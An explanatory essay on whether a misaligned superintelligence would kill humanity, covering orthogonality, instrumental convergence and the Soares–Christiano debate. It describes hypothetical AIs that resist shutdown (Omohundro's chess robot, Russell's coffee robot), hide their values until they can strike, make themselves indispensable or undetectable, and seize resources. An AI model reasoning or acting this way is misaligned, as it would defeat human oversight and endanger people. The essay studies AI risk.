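# Would a superintelligent AI kill us out of indifference or hostility? The argument, the evidence and the Terminator comparison

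## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science and strategy. None exists yet. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that companies or governments may soon build one, and that it could cause human extinction, meaning the death of every human. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race between the United States and China could end with people losing control of their future to far more intelligent agents, and perhaps not surviving. Extinction is a more extreme outcome than AI takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power whether or not anyone dies.

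People who hold this view usually say that the danger would come from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that it would bear no one any ill will. In a much-quoted line from *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it could find another use for the atoms in your body. The line was already in his August 2006 draft. Many who repeat it add that the danger is nothing like the *Terminator* films, in which an AI called Skynet wages open war on humanity. Others reply that the films show much the same mechanism, or that open conflict between people and machines is a real possibility that everyone should take seriously.

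### Motive and conduct

The dispute mixes the question of why an AI would act against people with the question of what it would do. Yudkowsky's passage answers both. Just before the line about atoms, he supposes an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, and remarks that it "need not bother with marching robot armies". His claim that the AI would not hate us is about its motive, while his remark about armies is about its conduct and depends on the nanotechnology. Without that technology, an AI with the same motive might need an army.

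Indifference means giving human welfare no weight, for or against. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a superintelligent system whose ambitious geoengineering project wrecks the ecosystem as a side effect. An AI has an instrumental reason to kill when the deaths would help it reach some other goal. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Hostility means wanting to harm people for its own sake. Writers on AI risk give it less attention, but some consider it possible. Replying to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano listed preferences that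 could lead AI systems to kill people, including that "they may just not like humans very much".

An AI that is indifferent to people can easily have instrumental reasons to harm them. The coffee robot's goal includes nothing about people, so the robot has no reason to avoid harming them if that helps it fetch coffee.

An AI might kill people through side effects, in a sudden attack that leaves no time to respond, or in an open war. Its motive would not determine which, since a hostile AI might work in secret and an indifferent one might fight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence without rivals could kill off all other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour, or block their attempts to interfere, in service of whatever top goal it had.

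The geoengineering example also shows how indifference can turn into active opposition. People would presumably try to stop the project, and the system would then, as the Future of Life Institute puts it, view their attempts "as a threat to be met". Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the same point about a chess-playing robot in a 2014 article, which Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) quotes. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has reason to acquire a further subgoal, "permanently stopping the roboticist". It would then be the roboticist's enemy in every practical sense, despite having no feelings about the roboticist. The publisher's press release for the article, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, likened the prospect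 to "a plot from The Terminator movie", although others use the same argument to reject the *Terminator* comparison.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that nobody should assume a mind clever enough to outwit humanity would also work out that killing people is wrong. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A system could be extremely good at all three and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

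Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If so, learning alone would never make an AI care about people. But the thesis does not need Hume to be right. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an AI could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan flawlessly. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of an imaginary hedonist who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Some philosophers would call this man irrational, but he might still be excellent at getting what he wants, and that is the ability that matters for predicting what a powerful system would do.

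The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not show that an indifferent superintelligence is likely. It also allows for a kind one. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom found nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt. He notes in his 2012 paper that the thesis also does not imply that engineers could easily give a system any goal they liked. In the same paper, he says that a machine that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That is a separate claim about engineering, and he made it years before companies trained large AI models on human writing. Experiments are needed to find out which goals such training produces.

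The economist Bryan Caplan, a well-known sceptic, grants the thesis in part. Yudkowsky listed the steps of his argument and asked which ones Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) agreed with part of one step, that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of it too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed.

### Instrumental convergence and the paperclips

The reason to expect an indifferent AI to be dangerous is instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to seek survival, resources and power. Indifference alone would not make an AI dangerous, because a machine that cared only about counting grains of sand might stay on a beach and count them.

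Omohundro (2008) gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". His chess robot comes from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of his talk on the paper. He said that without very careful design, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources, and generally behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

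Suppose the robot values only games won, expects to win N games if it stays on, and has a probability p of being unplugged before it plays any. Its expected total is (1 − p) × N. Any step that lowers p raises this total, unless it also reduces N enough to offset the gain. The formula doesn't include the welfare of the person reaching for the plug, which is all that indifference means here. The robot has a similar reason to acquire resources, because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal.

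The robot would also protect its goal, because it would win fewer games if it lost interest in chess. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, including one he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent in conflict with others can sometimes gain by changing its goals so that it values retribution even when retaliating harms it, and then showing the others the change. This deters them because they can see that it really wants to carry out its threat. An AI that started out indifferent could in this way come to want to harm others.

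Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 and dropped the word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. He observed that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, though nobody has a drive to file one. He named five things that an agent would have reason to want under a wide range of goals: its own survival, the preservation of its goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to many more readers.

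The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, well-meaning programmers mistakenly produce a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the whole Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. A modest target might not help much. Bostrom later considered an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't set back anything else it valued. Bostrom writes that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". In his list to Caplan, Yudkowsky connected the paperclips to his own sentence about atoms, arguing that a paperclip maximiser gives up some paperclips for as long as it leaves you alive.

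Yudkowsky had mentioned an AI devoted to making endless paperclips on a mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper, but he drew a different lesson. According to *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, he meant that people would give an AI some other goal and its internal processes would settle on one that looks arbitrary to a human, not that someone would foolishly order paperclips. If he is right, wording the instructions carefully offers little protection.

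Bostrom hedged the convergence thesis more than popular accounts tend to. It covers many agents and a wide range of situations, but not all. An agent without the technology to gather resources easily may find that gathering more is not worth the effort, and one that might face rivals of similar power has strategic considerations that Bostrom admitted nobody fully understands. Helping people could sometimes be an AI's best route to its goal, although he warned that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if destroying them became the better route. He also stressed that convergence does not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, since an observer can expect it to seek resources and safety without knowing how. This gap matters for the comparison with the films because the thesis is equally compatible with a robot army and a quiet laboratory.

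It is also an open question whether real AI systems are agents of the required kind. In a sceptical blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018) took Omohundro to be describing existing kinds of AI. An ordinary chess program fits his description badly, because it searches over legal moves on a board, and stopping someone from unplugging it is not a legal move. The argument needs a system that models the wider world, including itself, and plans actions in that world. Even for such a system, convergence does not settle how much it would gain by killing people, and Soares and Christiano disagree sharply about that.

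### How "not malice but competence" became the standard line

Stories about machines that destroy humanity are older than computers. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of ideas about AI risk includes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots grow in power and intelligence and kill every human but one. It also includes Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which the harm comes from obedience. Machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm do so by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

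The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, treated the danger of obedient machines as an engineering problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compared learning machines to the literal-minded magic of fairy tales. The sorcerer's apprentice gets a broom to carry water, cannot make it stop, and nearly drowns. Wiener also imagined a factory that runs for maximum output until the pile of unsaleable bottles bankrupts its owner, a clear forerunner of the paperclips example. He warned that a machine that learned to direct a push-button war by playing war games might win on points but lose the country. He wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Wiener also shared the older fear that machines would come to dominate people. In the same article he likened intelligent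 machines to the clever Greek slave who ends up controlling his Roman master, and he thought that the machine dominance the novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen was coming nearer.

The contrast between malice and competence became a slogan in the 2010s, largely in reaction to press coverage. In a public Q&A on Reddit in 2015, a teacher of AI asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about "The Terminator Conversation" that kept coming up in class. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking answered (reproduced in Tegmark 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He said a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match theirs. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* uses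 the same example in almost the same words. It dismisses the fear of machines turning evil as a "red herring" and criticizes newspaper articles that show an armed, evil-looking robot beside any warning about AI. The contrast still appears in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay, which predicts that human preferences will cease to matter "not because the system is hostile" but because people will have lost the power to enforce them.

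The slogan corrects a mistake about motive, and in that respect it is faithful to the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom. Taken alone it can mislead, because competence harms nobody without a goal that leads to harm. *Giant cheesecake fallacy* reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky himself mocks the leap from ability to outcome. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them. Hawking's full answer included the condition about goals that the slogan leaves out. We also can't predict from an AI's lack of malice how it would behave once people tried to stop it.

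### What can count as evidence

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so all the evidence about one is indirect. Philosophers can work out what follows from given assumptions about its goals and power. Formal models make such assumptions exact, for instance by comparing what an AI would gain from war and from trade, but their results are only as reliable as the quantities that go into them. Researchers also study whether and how an AI could physically kill everyone, but this work doesn't address its motive.

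Experiments on existing AI models come closest to observing an AI's motives. Researchers can change a model's goal, or threaten to shut it down, and see whether its behaviour changes. To distinguish hostility from instrumental reasons, they need cases where harming people would bring the model no advantage, since only a hostile system would then go out of its way to do so. However, the models they test are weaker than a superintelligence and may act differently if they detect the test. Incidents outside the laboratory are less artificial, but investigators have to infer an AI's motives from its actions. Surveys show what experts and the public believe, but expert opinion is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Public surveys are better suited to studying framing, which is another part of the dispute. They can test whether the words and images used to present the risk, including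 killer robots, change how seriously people take it.

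## The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone

Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence that gave human welfare no weight would not leave people alone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. He said nothing in the post was particularly new, but it spells out reasons that most warnings give in one sentence. The post explicitly assumes that the AI does not care about people at all. When commenters objected that an AI might care slightly, Soares replied that this was a separate question.

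### From indifference to extinction

Soares starts with the energy stored in living things. An AI could burn people and other living things as fuel to carry out its plans a little faster, which would be instrumental killing. He thinks even a small gain in speed would matter to an AI that wanted to use as much of the universe as possible, because the universe is expanding and every delay puts more galaxies out of reach for good.

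Soares argues that an AI with access to the Sun and the asteroids would still gain from harvesting Earth's biosphere whenever doing so yielded more energy than it used. Even if it left the biosphere alone, taking the Sun's energy would kill everyone. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. This would be side-effect killing, since the AI would be after the sunlight and would gain nothing from the deaths.

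Soares also gave a reason to kill people that is unrelated to energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which might be a serious threat to the first. This is the clearest case of instrumental killing, because the AI would gain from the deaths themselves. Soares considered a milder option, in which the AI monitors everyone and stops any attempt to build a rival, but thought that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them while they tried to subvert the system.

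One commenter on the post objected that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. A human body uses about 100 watts. Even if the guards used ten times as much per person, guarding eight billion people would take about 8 trillion watts, less than half of what humanity uses today. The AI could also confiscate the advanced chips that a rival would run on. The argument about rivals is therefore strongest for an AI that is just powerful enough to defeat humanity but doesn't yet have the resources to police it.

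Soares uses cows and horses to answer the hope that an AI would keep people because they are useful. People keep cows partly because they cannot yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and he thinks cow numbers might collapse once laboratories can grow meat. Horse numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. He argues that an AI would likewise stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. That would be instrumental killing, but a population can also shrink because nobody spends resources supporting it. Soares acknowledges that many horses are still alive because some people like having them around.

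MIRI's introduction *The Problem* (February 2025) repeats the arguments about resources and rivals, and adds that an AI that multiplied its machinery exponentially could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months through waste products and heat. These deaths would be a side effect of the AI's industry. This argument helps to explain why MIRI expects extinction and not just a very high death toll, since a war might miss people in remote places but a change in the whole planet's climate would reach them. When the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) asked whether even people in the Amazon or near the North Pole would die, Soares said they would, because most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world and humans can live only in a narrow range of conditions.

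### How much energy living things contain

Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, but he warned that he had not done the calculation for years. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Carbon makes up roughly half of dry biomass, which releases about 18 million joules per kilogram when it burns. All life on Earth therefore holds about

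1.1 × 10^15 kg × 1.8 × 10^7 J/kg ≈ 2 × 10^22 J.

Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 1.5 × 10^22 joules a day. All living things together hold about as much energy as the Sun delivers to Earth in a day and a third.

Soares's ratio is nearly right for land, where most of the biomass is. The living matter on an average square metre of land contains about 130 million joules, and the same area receives about 16 million joules of sunlight a day at ground level, a ratio of roughly eight to one. But the AI could burn the biosphere only once, and in a year the Sun delivers more than 250 times as much energy as the biosphere contains. Human bodies make up about a hundredth of one percent of living carbon and contain as much energy as the Sun delivers in less than half a minute.

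The energy in human bodies is therefore a weak reason to expect extinction. An indifferent AI would still take it if doing so produced a net gain, as Soares says, but the gain is so small that almost any reason to spare people would outweigh it. Christiano made a similar point in reply. An AI would gain much more from taking people's habitat. People need land, sunlight and a mild climate, and an AI building industry as fast as possible could take or ruin all of these.

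### How waste heat could make Earth uninhabitable

Humanity uses about 19 trillion watts of power, a figure mentioned on The Great Simplification (2022). Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times as much. Energy use would reach that level in fewer than 13 doublings, since 2^13 is 8,192.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If Earth had to shed twice as much heat, its temperature would therefore have to rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin, so its new temperature would be

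255 K × 2^(1/4) ≈ 303 K,

which is 48°C warmer. The greenhouse effect keeps the surface at about 288 kelvin, and multiplying that figure by 1.19 gives a rise of 54°C. Warming of about 50°C would raise the average surface temperature from 15°C to around 65°C. Some people might survive near the poles, but one more doubling of energy use would bring the average to about 100°C.

The calculation assumes that the energy is new to the planet, for example from nuclear fusion or from sunlight that the AI collects in space and beams down. An AI that ran on the sunlight already reaching Earth would add much less heat, although its solar panels would compete with plants for light. The calculation also assumes that the heat spreads evenly and that the planet's reflectivity and greenhouse effect stay the same. It probably understates the final warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which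 is a greenhouse gas. The oceans would delay the warming, though. If the top 70 metres of seawater had to warm along with the air, two-thirds of the rise would take between one and two years. For MIRI's "few months" to be right, energy use would therefore have to keep growing well past this point.

The time available depends mostly on how fast industry doubles. If energy use grew by 2% a year, 13 doublings would take more than four centuries. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the effect of AI on manufacturing, describes a much faster process in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Growth is faster still in the central scenario of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Spectator's summary describes small fusion generators that copy themselves every hour, crops that fail as solar cells darken the sky, and oceans that boil. If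 industry doubled every hour, 13 doublings would take 13 hours.

Christiano called climate damage from rapid industrialisation a much more important and plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. The physics is sound, but it is uncertain whether an AI would let the damage happen. It could industrialise more slowly, or move its industry into space, where the heat would not harm people.

People would also notice the warming. The same formula gives about 10°C after ten doublings, and governments would presumably have tried to stop the AI well before then. An AI could overheat the planet only if people had already lost the power to prevent it, so the waste-heat argument still requires some earlier conflict or surrender.

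### Why the AI might strike suddenly

People who warn that a superintelligence would remove humanity "efficiently" usually mean that it would choose the method that best served its own goal. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, urges readers to ask what the AI wants and how it could get more of that "cheaply and efficiently". A long war would be inefficient because it would take time, destroy power stations and factories that the AI could have used, and give people repeated chances to shut the AI down or build a rival.

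Suppose, for illustration, that people had a 0.5% chance of defeating the AI on each day of open fighting. The AI would have a 99.5% chance of surviving a one-day conflict, but only about a 37% chance (0.995^200) of surviving a 200-day war. Even an AI that was winning would therefore have good reason to finish quickly, or better still, to win before anyone knew a conflict had begun.

Yudkowsky has made this argument for years. In the premises he put to Caplan in 2016, he expected misaligned AIs to hide their real thoughts and show no sign of different values until they were nearly certain of winning from their first open strike. In a 2022 essay, he wrote that losing to such a system would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records him in 2023 again dismissing the idea of robot armies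 and predicting that an uncaring AI would find ways to kill people "quickly and reliably". MIRI's 2025 introduction likewise says that such an AI "will not offer a fair fight".

Yudkowsky does not claim to know how the attack would work. He compares it to playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A spectator can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison supports the idea that a better planner can win in ways nobody foresaw, but chess players start with equal forces. A strong human player can beat Stockfish if the program starts without its queen. An AI that started with a few data centres, against opponents who controlled the power supply, might be in a similar position.

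The research group AI Impacts published a more specific objection, arguing that an AI could destroy itself by suddenly killing everyone. People run the power plants and make the spare parts. The graphics processors that run AI systems last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it through apprenticeship. The AI could learn to do all this work itself, but it would have to practise to be sure, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

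One reader replied that the post made little effort to think creatively from the AI's position, and so missed ways around these obstacles. Companies might also remove some of the obstacles without being tricked. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the incentives to automate physical production will be huge, because cheap labour could relieve hunger and disease. For these reasons, people might build the robot factories that an AI would need.

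Yudkowsky's account allows for a period in which an AI still depends on people. According to *Foyle's Shortform*, he said in an October 2025 interview that an AI would avoid provoking people into switching it off while it ran in their data centres, and would try to move to its own hardware. MIRI likewise expects an AI to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" before moving against people, and allows that it might seize an unassailable position instead of attacking at once. An AI could therefore take control while people were still running the factories, and kill them years later when it no longer needed them.

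All of this assumes that the AI can choose when to act. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month might have to act before it was ready or lose the chance. If it acted early, the conflict might be neither quick nor secret.

### How confident the argument allows anyone to be

The argument has three main premises: the AI doesn't care about humans, its goals are open-ended enough that more resources always help, and it has overwhelming power. A commenter on Caplan's post gave each of four similar premises a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 6%. The choice of 50% was arbitrary, but multiplying is the right method if each probability assumes that the previous premises are true. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't act soon. Three premises multiply to 90% only if their probabilities average about 97%.

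Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to be certain. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from the supplement to their book, compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might save the friend, but that is no reason to drink the poison. Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it overwhelmingly likely that the AI would kill everyone, most probably by consuming Earth's resources.

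### No concern for humans

The case for expecting indifference depends on how companies make AI. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and cannot choose which drives the systems end up with. He compares this to evolution. Early humans evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food that kept them healthy, but their descendants invented junk food. Natural selection also favoured people who had more children, and people still invented birth control. He argues that an AI that behaves helpfully today could be following drives that will make it behave differently once it has more options. In his view, we can learn little from its good behaviour, because an AI that really cared about people would behave the same way.

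Caplan called the mere fact that AIs are not automatically nice "a flimsy reason to worry", since people are not automatically nice either. He thought Yudkowsky needed to show a real chance that AIs would be "dangerously un-nice". Caplan found that plausible only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he found this no scarier than the unpleasant governments that already exist. He thought AI might even make nuclear politics safer, because human error and passion had mattered so much there.

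Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximiser smarter than people would be harmless, that one would never become much smarter than people, or that nobody would build one by accident. Another commenter noticed that Caplan had already agreed that an AI could harm people without hating them, so the danger did not seem to require malevolent governments. After conceding that, Caplan needed some reason to think that harmful goals would be rare or that AIs would stay weak, and most of his reply was about how powerful AIs would be.

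An AI might also be somewhere between kind and indifferent. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that training on human culture could teach an AI to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI might not want to create humans but would leave existing ones alone. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

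He also doubts that a little concern would help. He told Clearer Thinking that people had some fondness for wolves and bred them into dogs. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of the book's supplement, describes an AI that values symmetry and finds humans very symmetrical. It would still have no reason to let them live freely when it could clone the most symmetrical ones and store them using few resources. The supplement compares this to egg farming, where an interest in eggs has led people to keep hens in miserable conditions.

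These examples support a weaker conclusion than extinction. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth, and humans bred and confined by an AI would be in a terrible position but not extinct. Part of the disagreement is about words, because Soares does not think an AI spares people if it replaces them with an improved copy of humanity.

### Open-ended goals

An AI that doesn't care about people might still have no use for the whole planet. AI Impacts doubts that a powerful AI would necessarily have long-term goals. Without them, it would have much less reason to gather resources, and the argument that it would want to kill everyone would be much weaker.

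MIRI answers that long-term goals come with the abilities that companies are trying to build. A system that can complete a difficult project over months has to anticipate obstacles, find ways around them, and keep going when its plans fail. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behaviour and thinks it requires no human-like desires or emotions.

This is a good reason to expect persistence, but a persistent system wouldn't necessarily want unlimited resources. It could work stubbornly for a month to design a bridge and then have no further use for energy or land. People might still be in danger if they tried to stop it during that month. Persistence alone doesn't support the arguments about burning the biosphere and overheating the planet, which involve an AI that keeps expanding. However, if an AI had many different drives, a single one that could always use more resources would be enough to keep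 it expanding. Soares considers this likely, because most of the strange things an AI might want would be easier to get with a bit more sunlight and a few more computers.

### Overwhelming power

Caplan objected most strongly to the idea that AI could become vastly more capable in a short time. He sided with the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008 about such a leap, which both men called "foom". Caplan added that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive, which would be in ten years. Yudkowsky refused to name a date for advanced AI, but said that if an AI could match people at everything an hour's conversation can test, he would be "pretty shocked" to find life continuing as normal two years later.

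Neither forecast looks good today. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before Caplan's ten years were up, and AI has advanced much faster than he seemed to expect. Today's models can also do much of what Yudkowsky's test would cover, and humanity has survived. This is some evidence against a very sudden leap, though not against superintelligence eventually arriving.

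Soares now says that runaway self-improvement is "not central at all" to his argument. MIRI relies more on speed and numbers. It asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits they could not develop technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments and construction take time. A commenter on Soares's post listed further bottlenecks, including energy, materials, cooling, regulation and competition from other AIs, and doubted that any AI could get around all of them within days. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in population and resources.

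Competition could also limit what any one AI could do. A commenter on Caplan's post expected a society of AIs with its own police force, in which a paperclip maximiser would do better to cooperate than to risk being switched off. Another asked where to find the human police force that protects squirrels and cockroaches. AIs might restrain one another without protecting people. In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant pointed out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly while they conquered everyone else.

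The objections about power concern how an AI would act more than whether it would have a reason to act. An indifferent AI with a huge advantage could strike without warning or build over people's habitat. One with a modest advantage would still have reason to compete with people for resources, but it might have to bargain with them or fight them openly.

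## What it would cost an AI to spare humanity

Soares's argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* concerns an AI that gives human welfare no weight. Christiano replied that even a tiny weight could change the outcome, because a powerful AI would gain so little by killing everyone. He guessed that killing people rather than sparing them would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Christiano still thought that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he did not think that an AI's pursuit of resources explained why the chance was closer to 50% than to 1%.

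Suppose that an AI would have to give up a fraction c of everything it could otherwise obtain in order to spare people, and that it would be willing to give up at most a fraction w. An AI that nobody can threaten spares people if w is greater than c. For an indifferent AI w is zero, so it kills people however small c is, as Soares says. But if c is a trillionth, any w above a trillionth is enough for the AI to spare them. The two arguments are compatible, and the two men disagree about how likely w is to be that close to zero.

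The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year. A trillionth of that is $100, or about a millionth of a cent per person, and a billionth is $100,000. Christiano thought most societies would give up much more than $100 a year for goals such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

### How much a month's delay would cost

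Christiano thought that sparing humanity would mainly slow an AI down. To keep Earth habitable, it would have to build its industry more slowly or build it elsewhere, and he guessed that the delay would be more like a month than a year.

The cost of a delay follows from the expansion of the universe, which Soares also relied on. A probe launched today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Launching it a year later shrinks that distance by about one light year. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost in a year is about

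3 × 1 / (1.65 × 10^10) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10.

A month's delay therefore costs about 1.5 × 10^-11 of the reachable universe, or one part in 66 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

In absolute terms, the same loss is large. There are perhaps 20 billion galaxies within reach, so a month's delay would lose the AI about a third of a galaxy, which could mean tens of billions of stars. Soares can therefore reasonably say that an AI would gain a great deal by hurrying, and Christiano can reasonably call that gain negligible as a share of the total. An AI that saw no value in people would take the extra stars, but one that valued them a little would have to give up only a tiny share of its resources to spare them.

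Christiano thought MIRI's picture of very rapid progress implied that sparing people would delay an AI by only hours or days. A one-day delay would lose the AI about one part in two trillion of what it could otherwise gain. If MIRI is right about how fast an AI would develop, the AI would give up even less by sparing people than Christiano supposed.

### A little sunlight

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods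 magnate, is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that the small loss is no reason to expect an AI to spare Earth, just as Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to send you $77.

Yudkowsky's figure assumes that the gap follows Earth around its orbit. A fixed ring left open all year would cover about 4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, and the same share of Arnault's money would be about $7 million. An AI could also keep people alive in a shelter with much less energy. Eight billion human bodies run on about 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output, although growing their food would take more.

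Several readers objected to the example. Arnault does give money away, around $100 million in total according to one commenter, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter pointed out that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has, which seems more sympathetic than a stranger's demand for cash. A third answered that an AI would have many other possible beneficiaries, including all the earlier AI models that led to it. Humans have preserved little land for chimpanzees and preserved none for the Neanderthals.

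Yudkowsky had anticipated the point about charity. He wrote that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and that whether he does depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on the size of his fortune. This is a good answer to people who argue from the size of the solar system, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who also thinks the outcome depends on what the AI wants. One commenter complained that the post ignored Christiano's case for expecting an AI to care a little about humans. Yudkowsky also denied that people could keep themselves safe by trading with the AI. Researchers have examined that claim in more detail with formal models of trade and war.

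### Whether an AI would care slightly about people

Christiano's evidence for slight concern begins with humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. People kill cows for gain, but he thinks they would not do so for an arbitrarily small gain. He estimates that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to giving weaker creatures what they want. One example cannot show that AIs will be the same, but it makes it odd to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to this, which would be less than a millionth of the human share.

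Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be messy. If they consist of many unrelated parts, at least one is more likely to favour people. Companies also train AI models to imitate humans, who are often kind, and reward them for treating users well. He could see the chance of an AI caring slightly about people being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. For example, early humans needed to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, and used empathy to work out what others were thinking. An AI has no such history. Christiano thought the length of the list weakened the argument. If many separate accidents each made humans kinder, kindness must be fairly easy to produce, and an AI's development will include accidents too.

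Christiano took another objection more seriously. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to notice when it didn't benefit them, whereas companies go on training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness kept reducing the AI's reward during training, it would eventually disappear. But he saw no reason for it to disappear if it didn't reduce the reward.

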